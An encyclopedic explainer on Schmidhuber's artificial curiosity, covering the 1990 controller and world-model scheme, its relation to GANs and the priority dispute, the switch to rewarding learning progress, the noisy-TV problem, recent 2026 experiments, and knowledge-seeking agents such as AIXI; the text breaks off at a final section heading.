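# Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity: controllers rewarded by world-model prediction errors

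## How does the 1990 scheme work, and in what sense are its two networks adversaries?

Artificial curiosity is a machine learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring. The agent has a predictive model of its surroundings. The original version rewards the agent when the model's predictions are wrong, while later versions reward it when the predictions improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, developed the technique in 1990 and 1991, and other researchers have since built variants. Schmidhuber has argued that generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method of generating images that became very popular after 2014, are a special case of his first design.

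### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial which behaviour brings the most reward over time, without being shown the right actions. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Usually the designer or the environment sets this reward, which is then called external. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) gives the standard examples of "pain", a negative number, for bumping against a wall, and pleasure for reaching a goal that a teacher has chosen.

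Schmidhuber's agents have two neural networks, a controller and a world model. The controller learns to choose actions that bring reward. The world model learns to predict the agent's next observation from its past observations and actions.

Besides forecasting, the world model lets the controller learn by gradient descent. In this method, the training program works out how a tiny change to each of a network's weights would alter the error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. The program can't do this for the controller directly, because the collision happens in the world, and the program has no derivatives for the world. No teacher supplies the correct motor command either, since the designer knows only what the agent should end up observing. But if the world model is itself a neural network, the program can compute how a small change in the action would change the predicted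 observation, and use the result to adjust the controller's weights. The title of Schmidhuber's 1990 report opens with a phrase for this, "making the world differentiable". Paul Werbos and Michael Jordan had already proposed controllers that learn through a model network.

A world model can learn only from what the agent encounters, and earlier designs explored poorly. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) lists several that trained their models by random search, including one of Schmidhuber's own. Richard Sutton's DYNA systems did a little better by adjusting the probability of an experiment according to how long ago the agent had last tried one of that type. Random search works in a small world, but in a large one the agent spends most of its time on things the model already predicts well and may take very long to find the rest. Curiosity was meant to direct the agent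 towards what the model still predicts poorly.

### The 1990 design

Several publications share the design between them. Technical report FKI-126-90, which akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, dates to February and November 1990, describes the two interacting networks and contains an early statement of the curiosity idea. A paper for the 1990 International Neural Network Conference (INNC) in Paris covers the algorithm for avoiding "pain". The paper devoted to curiosity and boredom appeared in 1991, in the proceedings of a conference on the simulation of adaptive behavior (SAB). Schmidhuber's other 1991 paper, for the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN), summarizes how the SAB system worked. By that account, one cycle of the agent's life runs roughly like this:

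1. The controller reads the current observation and emits an action.
2. The world model reads the observation and the action. It predicts the next observation and the rewards that will come with it. One extra output unit predicts how large the model's own error is going to be.
3. The environment responds, and the program measures how far the prediction was off, for instance as half the sum of the squared differences.
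4. Gradient descent adjusts the world model so that it would have come closer. The same pass corrects the extra unit, whose target is a function of the error just made (in the simplest case, a linear one).
5. The controller's weights move in whatever direction would have driven the extra unit higher. The derivative runs from that unit back through the world model to the action, and from the action into the controller.

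Both networks are recurrent, meaning each feeds some of its activity back as input for the next step. This gives them a memory. A robot that has turned away from an open door no longer sees it, and a model without memory could not predict what happens when the robot turns round. Schmidhuber's 2005 review describes the predictor as using the entire history of inputs and actions.

The program measures the true error in step 3, but it needs the extra unit to train the controller. The true error is available only after the environment has responded, and the program cannot differentiate that response with respect to the action. It can differentiate the unit's forecast, which is an ordinary network output, so the controller learns to increase this estimate of the model's error. If the estimate is too high for some action, the controller will try that action, the measured error will be lower than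 predicted, and step 4 will reduce the estimate.

Others arrived at similar arrangements. Sebastian Thrun and Knut Möller described a "competence network" in March 1991. In 2018 Haber, Mrowca and colleagues paired a world model with a separate "self-model" that tracks the world model's errors, in a simulated agent that moves about and plays with objects.

The world model already predicts several rewards, including pain, and curiosity adds the model's predicted error as another. The controller learns to keep pain at zero and the predicted error high by the same gradient method, so curiosity needs no separate learning mechanism.

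The timing of the learning matters, though. Schmidhuber had described two schedules for training a controller and a model of this kind. One trains the model alone, freezes it, then trains the controller. The other trains both at once, so that the model concentrates on the parts of the environment the controller encounters and can adapt if the environment changes, but the controller's gradients come from a model that may still be wrong. For curiosity, the simultaneous schedule is the only sensible one, because a frozen model would keep making the same mistakes and the controller would keep collecting reward for them.

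This scheme produces boredom, Schmidhuber's name for the loss of reward in a situation that the model has mastered, without any further mechanism. Suppose a robot happens on a light switch. The model predicts that the room will stay dark, so the error is large when the robot presses the switch and the lamp comes on. The controller receives a high reward for this error and learns to press the switch again. Each press also trains the model, which eventually predicts the light correctly. As the error shrinks, so does the extra unit's forecast, until pressing the switch brings less reward than some action whose outcome the model still gets wrong, and the controller moves on.

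All of this depends on the model being able to learn to predict the situation. Schmidhuber conceded in 2005 that the 1990 principle "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that a high error would lead to improvement. That assumption fails for pure noise, so he changed the reward in 1991.

### One number, two directions

The two training rules pull on the same quantity. Call the model's prediction error e. The world model changes its weights to make e small, and the controller changes its weights to make e large. The controller has no access to the model's weights and can act on e only by choosing what the model has to predict. Written as a formula, with E for the average and the sum running over time steps, the game is

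min over model weights, max over controller weights, of E[ Σ e(t) ].

Game theorists call this a minimax game, and a zero-sum one if each side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Schmidhuber (2019) describes his early system this way, since one network minimizes the function that the other maximizes. The networks are adversaries only in that their objectives have opposite signs. The controller still helps the world model, at least where there is something to learn, because by seeking out errors it supplies the examples from which the model can learn the most.

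The zero-sum description holds only while there is no external reward. With external reward, the controller maximizes that reward plus the model's error, while the model still minimizes error alone. The two payoffs then sum to the external reward, which varies with what the agent does. Suppose running into a certain wall gives an external reward of −1, for pain, and the model's error there is 0.3, while the open floor gives no external reward and the model predicts it perfectly. A controller rewarded only for the model's error heads for the wall, where it gets 0.3 instead of 0. If the pain also counts, the controller gets −0.7 at the wall and 0 on the floor, so it stays on the floor. The model's error is also lower there, so both networks do better on the floor than at the wall, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

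A smaller deviation from the minimax formula remains even without external reward. The extra unit belongs to the world model's network, so the model's training objective also includes a term for forecasting its own error, and the controller learns from this forecast rather than from the error itself. The minimax formula describes the two networks' objectives, which the running system approximates.

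### From a curious agent to a GAN

A GAN also consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into, say, a picture of a face. The discriminator receives both generated pictures and real photographs, and outputs the probability that each one is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which gave the method its name, compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

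Schmidhuber derives a generative adversarial network (GAN) from the 1990 agent by simplifying it. Each trial lasts for a single action, which is a complete picture. The controller has no inputs, so only its internal randomness varies what it does. The environment returns 1 if the picture belongs to a given set, such as a collection of photographs, and 0 if it does not. The world model still predicts how the environment will respond to an action, but here that means classifying the picture as real or not. This makes the controller a generator and the world model a discriminator.

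Suppose the controller produces a fake picture and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being real. The environment returns 0 because the picture is fake, so the controller's reward is the squared error, (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If the model had given the fake a probability of 0.1, the reward would have been only 0.01. The controller therefore maximizes the model's error on its fakes by making them pass for real. The model then learns to rate such pictures lower, and the controller has to produce better ones.

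In a GAN, the learning signal also travels from the discriminator's output back through the discriminator into the generator, just as the 1990 signal travels back through the world model into the controller. Only the error-predicting unit becomes redundant, because the environment's answer for a fake is always 0. The error is therefore the square of the model's output, which the program can differentiate directly.

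The 2014 paper scores mistakes with logarithms instead of squared error. If D is the discriminator's output, the discriminator is trained to maximize the average of log D over real pictures plus the average of log(1 − D) over fakes, and the generator is trained to minimize that sum. A fake rated 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the discriminator's loss, compared with 0.81 under squared error. This changes how steeply errors are penalized but not the solution of the game. For a picture with density p among the real ones and q among the fakes, the squared error p(1 − D)² + qD² is smallest at D = p/(p + q), which is also the optimal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues derive for the logarithmic score. Substituting this value leaves an error of pq/(p + q), which, added up over all pictures, is largest when p = q everywhere. Under either score, then, the ideal game ends with fakes that follow the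 same distribution as the real pictures and a discriminator that outputs ½ for every picture.

The real photographs used in GAN training are harder to map onto the 1990 scheme. A curious agent's world model learns from the consequences of the agent's own actions. An untrained generator will practically never produce a picture in the collection, so a model that saw only the generator's output would learn to answer 0 every time. Its error would vanish, and the generator would stop improving before it had learned anything about faces. GAN training prevents this by also showing the discriminator real examples, as many as fakes in each batch. The world model in the 1990 scheme could be given extra examples too, but a GAN needs them to work.

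One could also fairly object that a GAN labels pictures by their origin, not by whether they belong to the set of real pictures. A generated picture counts as fake even if it matches a photograph pixel for pixel, whereas Schmidhuber's environment would output 1. The objection is minor because an exact match is extremely unlikely when pixel values are finely graded. Allowing for the extra examples and the different score, the reduction holds.

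### The dispute

The dispute over GANs began before this derivation, with another of Schmidhuber's inventions, predictability minimization. This method, from the early 1990s, trains an encoder network to turn data into a code of several units. For each unit, a predictor network learns to predict its value from all the others, while the encoder learns to make that value hard to predict. If this works, the units become statistically independent, so each carries information that the others do not.

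In 2014, a reviewer of *Generative Adversarial Nets* (GANs) for the machine learning conference NIPS raised its resemblance to predictability minimization (PM). "Reviewer 19", whose report is on the paper's NIPS page, pointed out that PM turns complicated data into independent outputs, while GANs turn independent random inputs into complicated data. The reviewer asked whether the new method should perhaps be called "inverse PM". Goodfellow et al. replied that PM's competition was "more qualitative than formal", with a separate objective for each network, whereas the two networks in a GAN play a minimax game on a single value function.

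The published GAN paper names predictability minimization as the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and lists three differences. First, competition is the only training criterion in a GAN, while in predictability minimization it only regularizes a network that has some other task. Second, a GAN's generator passes a high-dimensional output to the discriminator, while predictability minimization compares single numbers. Third, GAN training is a minimax game, while predictability minimization is an ordinary optimization problem.

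In 2019 Schmidhuber disputed the last of these claims, arguing that predictability minimization is also a minimax game because the encoder maximizes the same function that the predictor minimizes. He is right about the core of the method. The game is no longer strictly zero-sum if the encoder has another objective, such as keeping enough information to reconstruct the data, but the same is true of a curious agent with external reward. The claim about regularization also looks doubtful. A passage from the original paper, reproduced on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, presents the method as a "general principle for unsupervised learning" with "two opposing forces", which suggests it was more than an addition to some other task. The difference in direction that Reviewer 19 described does hold, since the older method encodes existing data and a GAN produces new data.

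Ian Goodfellow, the GAN paper's first author, responded in a March 2017 post that is copied on the same Stack Exchange page. He identified Schmidhuber as the reviewer who had proposed "inverse PM", and wrote that he saw no "significant connection" between the two methods. He said he had no trouble acknowledging related algorithms, such as noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns by distinguishing data from noise. He and Schmidhuber intended to write a joint paper on the methods' similarities and differences if they could agree on them. Readers of the page were still waiting for that paper in July 2017.

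Goodfellow's replies of 2014 and 2017 both concern predictability minimization and came before the 2019 derivation. The related-work section of the 2014 paper does not discuss curiosity. akmaier, a third party, sides with Schmidhuber on the dates and calls the SAB paper the first peer-reviewed one on a "GAN-style adversarial system".

Still, deriving one method from another afterwards is no evidence of where the later method came from. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow recalls a going-away party in Montreal in 2014 where fellow students wanted to judge generated photos by checking statistics over every triplet of pixels. There were far too many triplets to fit in the computer's memory, so he suggested letting a second network learn which features to check. He says he tried it that night on small images of handwritten digits, and it worked on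 the first run.

People can arrive at the idea independently. Olli Niemitalo, by his own description not a neural network researcher, published much the same idea on his blog in 2010 as a way to fill in the missing parts of an image. His version included a classifier trained on squared error, but he never implemented it.

It is well documented that Schmidhuber was the first to propose the general scheme, in which one network learns to maximize another's prediction error. The 2014 GAN paper applied the scheme to generating data, analyzed where the ideal game ends, and included sample images that persuaded people to work on GANs. It received the Test of Time Award in 2024 from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), though Goodfellow says other methods had overtaken GANs by then. He had earlier asked the NIPS organizers whether Schmidhuber could file a formal complaint for a committee to judge, and they told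 him that no such process existed.

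## Why did Schmidhuber switch from rewarding errors to rewarding improvement?

The 1990 reward works well if learning can reduce every large error. In his 1991 IJCNN paper, Schmidhuber identified two problems with it. If the environment is partly random, the model keeps making errors that no training can remove, and the controller keeps getting rewarded for them. Some parts of the world are also much harder to learn than others, and a controller that seeks the largest errors won't necessarily start with the easier parts. In both cases, the controller has no estimate of how much further training would improve the model.

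### Three rooms

Suppose the agent can enter three rooms, each showing one number. The error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and that number. The model already predicts room A perfectly. Room B always shows 1. The model first predicts 0, and each visit moves its prediction halfway to 1, so its errors are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. Room C shows 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. The model has settled on 0.5 there, the best constant guess, and its error is always 0.25.

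Under the error reward, room B gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0.25 on the second, while room C gives 0.25 on every visit. From the third visit on, room B gives less than room C, so the controller ends up staying in room C permanently. The total reward from room B is at most 4/3, and six visits to room C give more than that.

The improvement reward is instead the amount by which the model's error falls. The controller gets 0.75 on its first visit to room B, 0.1875 on the second and 0.047 on the third, and it gets nothing in room C. The rewards from room B can never add up to more than 1, the model's initial error there.

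A fourth room, whose pattern is learnable but difficult, illustrates the second fault. Its error starts at 1, and each visit removes one per cent of what is left. A controller that always picks the room with the largest error will visit this one well over a hundred times before its error falls below the 0.25 left in room B. Under the improvement reward, the controller earns about 0.01 per visit to the hard room, so it first visits room B four times, until another visit there would earn less than 0.01, and then moves to the hard room.

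### The 1991 algorithm

Comparing the model's error on an observation before and after training on it is a misleading measure of improvement when observations are noisy. Suppose the model in room C still moves its prediction halfway towards whatever it sees. The coin comes up 1, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.75, and the error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. The controller would earn a reward of 0.1875, as much as for the second visit to room B. Yet the model has got worse, because its expected error on the next toss has risen to 0.3125.

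Schmidhuber's system instead rewards the controller for changes in a running estimate of the error. A separate network, the confidence module, learns to predict the world model's error, as the extra output unit did in the 1990 system. Its learning rate is small, so its output settles near the average error for similar situations. The paper lists several quantities the module could estimate, including the probability that a prediction is wrong and the expected squared error, either for the whole observation or for each component.

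The reward at each step is

external reward + (module's output before its update − module's output after it),

with both outputs computed for the same situation. If the estimated error falls, the controller gains. If it rises, the controller loses. In a noisy room the estimate drifts up about as often as down, and the payments cancel on average.

The controller's curiosity goal is to maximize the expected value of d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …, where d₁ is the next fall in estimated error, d₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1). This lets the controller give up reward now for more learning later. With γ = 0.9, a fall of 0.75 two steps later counts as about 0.61, which is enough to justify crossing two familiar rooms to reach it.

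Any reinforcement learning method could pursue this goal. Schmidhuber chose Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had introduced in 1989. It learns a value for every pair of situation and action, namely the discounted reward to expect after taking that action there. One step of the loop goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the controller's action with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random one.
2. The world model makes its prediction, the environment responds, and the program trains first the world model and then the confidence module. The change in the module's output, plus any external reward, is the reward for this step.
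3. The program moves the value of the action just taken towards that reward plus γ times the value of the new situation.
4. The program trains the controller to choose the action with the highest value in the old situation, and records that value as the value of the situation.

The module's estimate can lag behind the model's error. If the estimate starts at 0 in room B and moves a tenth of the way to each new error, it rises to 0.1 and then 0.115 before it begins to fall. The controller is therefore penalized on the two visits when the model learns most. A module that starts at 1 avoids the penalty but rewards the controller late. The algorithm starts from random values, so early rewards partly reflect the module's calibration.

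The same paper proposes an alternative without a confidence module. A network learns to predict how training will change the model's output in a given situation, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. Noise pushes the output in both directions, so the predicted change is close to zero.

In every version, the controller earns reward only when the world model's estimated error falls, so both benefit when the model improves. The minimax interpretation of the 1990 scheme therefore doesn't apply to rewarding improvement, and neither does the derivation of GANs from it.

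### The first experiment

Reiner Wahnsiedler ran the experiment for the 1991 paper. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states. Some of the world's reactions were random and others were deterministic. No model could learn to predict the random reactions, so the test measured the world model's squared error only on the deterministic ones. This error fell up to ten times faster when the agent was rewarded for improving the model than when it searched at random. Schmidhuber attributes this to the agent soon finding the states where the model could still improve and concentrating on them.

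This supports the claim that directed exploration beats undirected exploration in such a world, but it doesn't show that the improvement reward beats the error reward, because the only comparison was with random search. "Up to" gives the best case, and the paper doesn't report the number of runs or how much their results varied. Schmidhuber expected larger benefits in more complex environments, but a world with 100 states was too simple to test that.

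### From prediction to compression

In a 1995 variant, the world model predicted probabilities, and the reward was how far an observation shifted its distributions, measured by the relative entropy between the distributions before and after. A 1997 version returned to a zero-sum game in a different form. Two modules proposed experiments and bet against each other on the outcomes, and the winner gained the reward that the loser lost.

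Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, put these forms under one principle. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps trying to compress it. Its curiosity reward is the number of bits saved by each improvement to the compressor. Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as an example of a large saving, because a short formula replaces long records of falling apples and many other observations. The agent gets no reward for sitting in the dark, because the resulting history is already easy to compress, or for watching white noise on a screen, because that history will never become compressible.

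Compression also covers regularities that statistics miss. The digits of π look random to a learner that predicts each digit from the few before it, yet a very short program produces all of them. An agent that could search for programs would therefore find π more interesting than noise, unlike an agent with such a learner.

*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) explains how a controller could know that it will learn something in a place it has never been. If every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise, the controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

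A fair measure of progress also compares the old and new models on the same data, ideally the entire history. When a neural network learns about one thing, its predictions about another can get worse. If the reward depends only on the current situation, as in 1991, the controller isn't penalized for this loss and is rewarded again when the model relearns what it lost. The systems built up to 2010 nevertheless checked only parts of the history, because checking all of it takes longer as the history grows.

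### The noisy television

Deep learning researchers later returned to rewarding prediction errors. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues measured these errors in learned features of the image instead of raw pixels, choosing features that help to infer which action the agent took. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues studied such rewards on a large scale and gave the first fault, illustrated by room C, its modern name, the noisy-TV problem. Bhaskara explains in the blog post *Curiosity-Critic* that an agent in front of a television playing white noise will watch it forever, because nothing else in the room is as hard to predict.

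Learned features do not reliably solve the problem. According to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), they may still encode noise that the agent cannot control, which keeps the reward high. Random network distillation (RND), introduced in 2018, instead trains a network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The error is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks as they become familiar, so it measures novelty but can't detect when something that was too difficult has become learnable.

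Researchers still use error rewards where noise is less of a concern. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds one to the training of an agent that works with images and language. The agent's prediction error vanishes early, the opposite of the problem noise causes. The paper calls this "curiosity drain" and uses a curriculum to send the agent back to familiar states to look for finer detail.

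### Testing improvement rewards in 2026

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from the fall in error over the whole history, which takes too much computation to measure at every step. When these falls are added up over a complete training run, without discounting, almost all the terms cancel. Each visit then contributes only the error at the time minus the error that the fully trained model would make in the same situation. The fully trained model's error is unknown, so a small network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors left after each training step. The agent's reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate.

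They tested this in April 2026 on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts just inside the noisy half and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent in those cells late in training.

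| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Current error minus the critic's estimate | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| The same, with a lookup table as critic | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.939 | 32.2% |
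| Rarity of visits to the cell | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | 0% |

The error reward failed completely. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so this model learned nothing about the left half. The critic also clearly outperformed random moves, although the open grid suits random moves, as Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge. In a maze, a random walk would seldom reach the learnable part.

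In the table, rewarding the fall in error after one training step did worse than giving no reward. Bhaskara and Wang label this row with Schmidhuber's 1991 IJCNN paper, but their version leaves out the paper's confidence module. It scores the model twice on the same observation, the method that gave a reward of 0.1875 for a coin toss in room C. The experiment therefore confirms that the crude version fails but does not test the 1991 algorithm. Their critic closely resembles the confidence module, since both learn to predict the world model's error. The 1991 system rewards changes in that prediction, while the 2026 system rewards the error in excess of it.

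Time spent in the learnable half does not explain the ranking either. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more time there than the random agent but ended with more than twice the random agent's error. The lookup-table critic came close to the best result while spending only 32 per cent of its time there. Which cells the agent visited, and when, must have mattered as well. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method outside this small grid.

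Rewarding improvement also requires updating the model at every step, which is slow for a large network. In June 2026, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether in-context learning could avoid these updates. They train a sequence model on many environments of one type, then freeze its weights. In a new environment, the model uses the history so far to improve its predictions.

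Their proofs compare several rewards with the information gain, which is roughly how much the agent learns from an observation about the hidden rules of its environment. The average surprise of an observation equals the information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the rules. In room C, the information gain is zero and the remaining randomness is one bit per toss, for as long as the agent stays.

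Computing classic learning progress requires knowing how well the updated model would have predicted the observation it has just seen. A frozen sequence model generally cannot provide this, because once it has read the observation it predicts only what comes next. Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions matches the information gain in every environment. They propose rewarding an observation for improving the predictions of everything that follows. This reward is too high when one state helps to predict the next for reasons that teach the agent nothing. For instance, seeing where a ball is helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows how balls move.

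The difficulty disappears in tasks where each result depends only on the action and the hidden rules, as in a series of separate experiments. There one can use the model to calculate the probability that repeating the last action would give the same result. On average, learning progress then somewhat overstates the information gain, because it scores the updated model on data the model has just learned from. The reward for later predictions somewhat understates the gain.

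Elmoznino and colleagues tried the rewards on three tasks of this kind:

- **An unknown function.** The agent measures it at points on a board of 8 by 8 tiles, where every other tile adds strong noise.
- **Mastermind.** The agent has eight guesses to find a code of seven pegs in six colours, one of 279,936 possibilities. In a noisy version, the game replaces every guessed peg of one secret colour with a random colour before scoring.
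- **Alchemy.** The agent has five trials to discover how six potions transform 108 types of stone. The noisy version gives random results for one type.

Without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as the alternatives. With noise, it did worse than random choices in all three tasks, while both improvement rewards still worked well. On the unknown function, agents given the improvement rewards did as well as one trained directly on the final test score. These results are better evidence for the 1991 switch than the grid experiment because they compare error and improvement rewards with the same predictor on several problems. However, they cover only short series of separate experiments, and an agent that moves through a world faces the harder case described in the impossibility proof.

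### Which curiosity rewards are admissible?

"Learning progress" has no agreed definition, as *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* points out, and the choice of measure can change what the agent does. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example with four unknown bits, where one option reveals all four at once and the other reveals three one after another but never the fourth.

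Suppose the reward is the total change in the agent's probabilities for the sixteen possibilities. Learning everything at once changes them by 1.875 in total, while learning a single bit changes them by 1, so the worse option, learning three bits one at a time, gets a higher reward of 3. If the reward is instead the number of bits of uncertainty removed, the better option gets 4 and the worse one gets 3. A reward defined as the fall in one fixed quantity adds up to the starting value minus the final value, so the agent cannot increase its reward by splitting a lesson into pieces. Viteri and colleagues also describe a two-button case in which an agent can maximize compression progress and still learn less than it could have. In that case, the compressor's description language is fixed without regard to which worlds are possible.

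Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, try to narrow the choice of reward by proof. They consider rewards that depend only on the probability density assigned to a state, and impose two conditions. First, the reward must stay the same as the agent continues to interact with the environment. Second, merging states must not lower the total curiosity reward, and must raise it if the merger loses information. The only rewards that meet both conditions are strictly concave functions of 1/p, where p is the share of time the agent spends in the state. Such a reward is higher for rarely visited states, but rises more and more slowly as 1/p grows. Two established methods use rewards of this kind, one that rewards low visit counts and one that spreads visits as evenly as possible.

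The abstract presents this as a constraint on intrinsic rewards in general, but the theorem covers only rewards of the assumed form. The improvement reward depends on how the model changes, which can't be determined from visit frequencies, so the proof neither allows it nor rules it out. In an appendix, Nedergaard and Morales relate the error reward to their family of rewards, where it measures surprise relative to the next step instead of the agent's long-run behaviour. They add that rewards based on visits tend to do better in practice. That held in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, where rewarding rare visits led to a final error of 5.588, against 7.114 for rewarding prediction error. But a reward for rarity doesn't distinguish a coin toss from a learnable pattern, and on its own it would send the agent to rooms A, B and C equally often.

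## How is artificial curiosity related to knowledge-seeking agents?

Schmidhuber's error and improvement rewards both have counterparts in the theory of idealized agents, which ignores limits on computation and asks how an agent ought to explore. Marcus Hutter proposed the best known of these agents, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts with one hypothesis for every environment that a program could compute. It gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments count for more. After every observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update the weights, multiplying each by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the observation and then rescaling them. It looks ahead over all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K in general.

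AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploration to increase its reward. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) explains Laurent Orseau's 2010 theorem that AIXI eventually treats its current behaviour as good enough and, in some environments, then falls short of the best achievable reward forever.

Orseau also objected to AIXI's reward because some "teacher" has to define it, so AIXI isn't fully autonomous (Orseau, 2011, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*). He kept AIXI's hypotheses and planning but replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he adds that this removes a standard dilemma of reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent has to divide its time between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones, but a knowledge-seeking agent collects reward by exploring. The designer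 still has some influence, since the choice of hypotheses and starting weights determines what counts as knowledge.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) described an early knowledge-seeking agent. Its hypotheses are deterministic programs, and its utility is minus the total weight of the programs that still fit its history. The agent gains by ruling programs out, so it looks for observations it doesn't expect. The paper contrasts it with a prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 for each correct prediction and therefore prefers a world it already understands. The controller and the world model in the 1990 scheme have similarly opposed goals, but they are parts of one agent.

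### Entropy and information

Two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent have come out of this work, and they differ in what they count as knowledge. Both predict by averaging over their hypotheses. If w(ν) is the current weight of hypothesis ν and ν(e) is the probability it gives to an observation e, the agent's own prediction is

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

Orseau's 2011 entropy-seeking agent receives a reward of −log₂ ξ(e) for observing e. An observation with probability ½ under ξ earns 1 bit, and one with probability ⅛ earns 3 bits. The expected reward under ξ is the entropy of ξ, which measures how unpredictable the next observation is. The reward has no upper limit, so extremely rare events are very attractive to the agent. Orseau also defined a variant with the reward −ξ(e), which has an upper limit.

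The information-seeking agent comes from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Its reward depends on the weights of the hypotheses. Aslanides writes it as the entropy of the weights before the observation minus their entropy afterwards, in other words the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. Before acting, the agent can calculate the expected information gain, which equals

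Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), where KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log₂ (ν(e)/ξ(e)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to record what world ν produces with a code designed for the prediction ξ. It is zero if ν and ξ predict the same thing. An action therefore has a high expected information gain when the hypotheses disagree about its result.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two buttons. Button X always shows 1 under the first hypothesis and always shows 0 under the second. Button Y shows the result of a fair coin toss under both. Before the first press of X, the agent predicts 1 with probability ½, while the first hypothesis gives 1 a probability of 1 and the second gives 0 a probability of 1. The divergence between each hypothesis and the agent's prediction is therefore log₂(1/½) = 1 bit, and so is the average. For button Y, both hypotheses assign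 the same probabilities as the agent, so both divergences are zero.

| Press | Entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| X, first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| X, afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Y, any time | 1 bit | 0 |

At first the entropy-seeking agent has no preference between X and Y. Once it has pressed X, pressing it again earns nothing, so it presses Y forever. It might also start with Y and never find out which hypothesis is true, since a hundred presses of Y earn the same as one press of X and 99 of Y. The information-seeking agent presses X, gains one bit and has nothing left to learn from either button.

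If the agent doesn't know the odds of the coin, tossing it does give the agent some information. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the first toss has an expected gain of about 0.28 bits. The expected gain is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tosses, and after a hundred it is below 0.01 bits. The agent gradually loses interest as it learns the odds, although each toss remains about as unpredictable as before.

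### Two similar corrections

The entropy-seeking agent resembles the controller with the error reward. Its reward, −log₂ ξ(e), is a prediction error on a logarithmic scale, and like the squared error Schmidhuber used in 1990, it rewards noise. Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and that elsewhere it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The information-seeking agent corresponds to the controller with the improvement reward, since both reward learning but not noise. Schmidhuber, between 1990 and 1991, and Orseau, between 2011 and 2013, each started by rewarding surprise and later corrected the reward because of noise.

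The correction makes no difference in a deterministic world. No randomness remains once the agent knows the rules, so the entropy equals the expected information gain, as it does for the first press of X.

Aslanides instead calls the entropy-seeking agent "closely related" to Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress. The comparison fits deterministic worlds, where surprise and learning coincide, but not noisy ones, where the agent keeps seeking out white noise indefinitely even though it offers no compression progress. Schmidhuber's reward for prediction error is a better match for the entropy-seeking agent.

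Orseau arrived at these agents through Hutter's theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which supplies AIXI's weights. The abstracts of the 2011 and 2013 papers don't mention Schmidhuber. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau discusses several of Schmidhuber's other ideas, including the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement, but not artificial curiosity. The two groups were in contact, since Orseau's co-author Mark Ring worked at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute in Switzerland. Later writers have connected the two ideas. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits knowledge-seeking agents both to Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter and to the 1995 paper by Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in which an agent was already rewarded for shifts in its model's probabilities.

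### Optimal exploration from Schmidhuber's group

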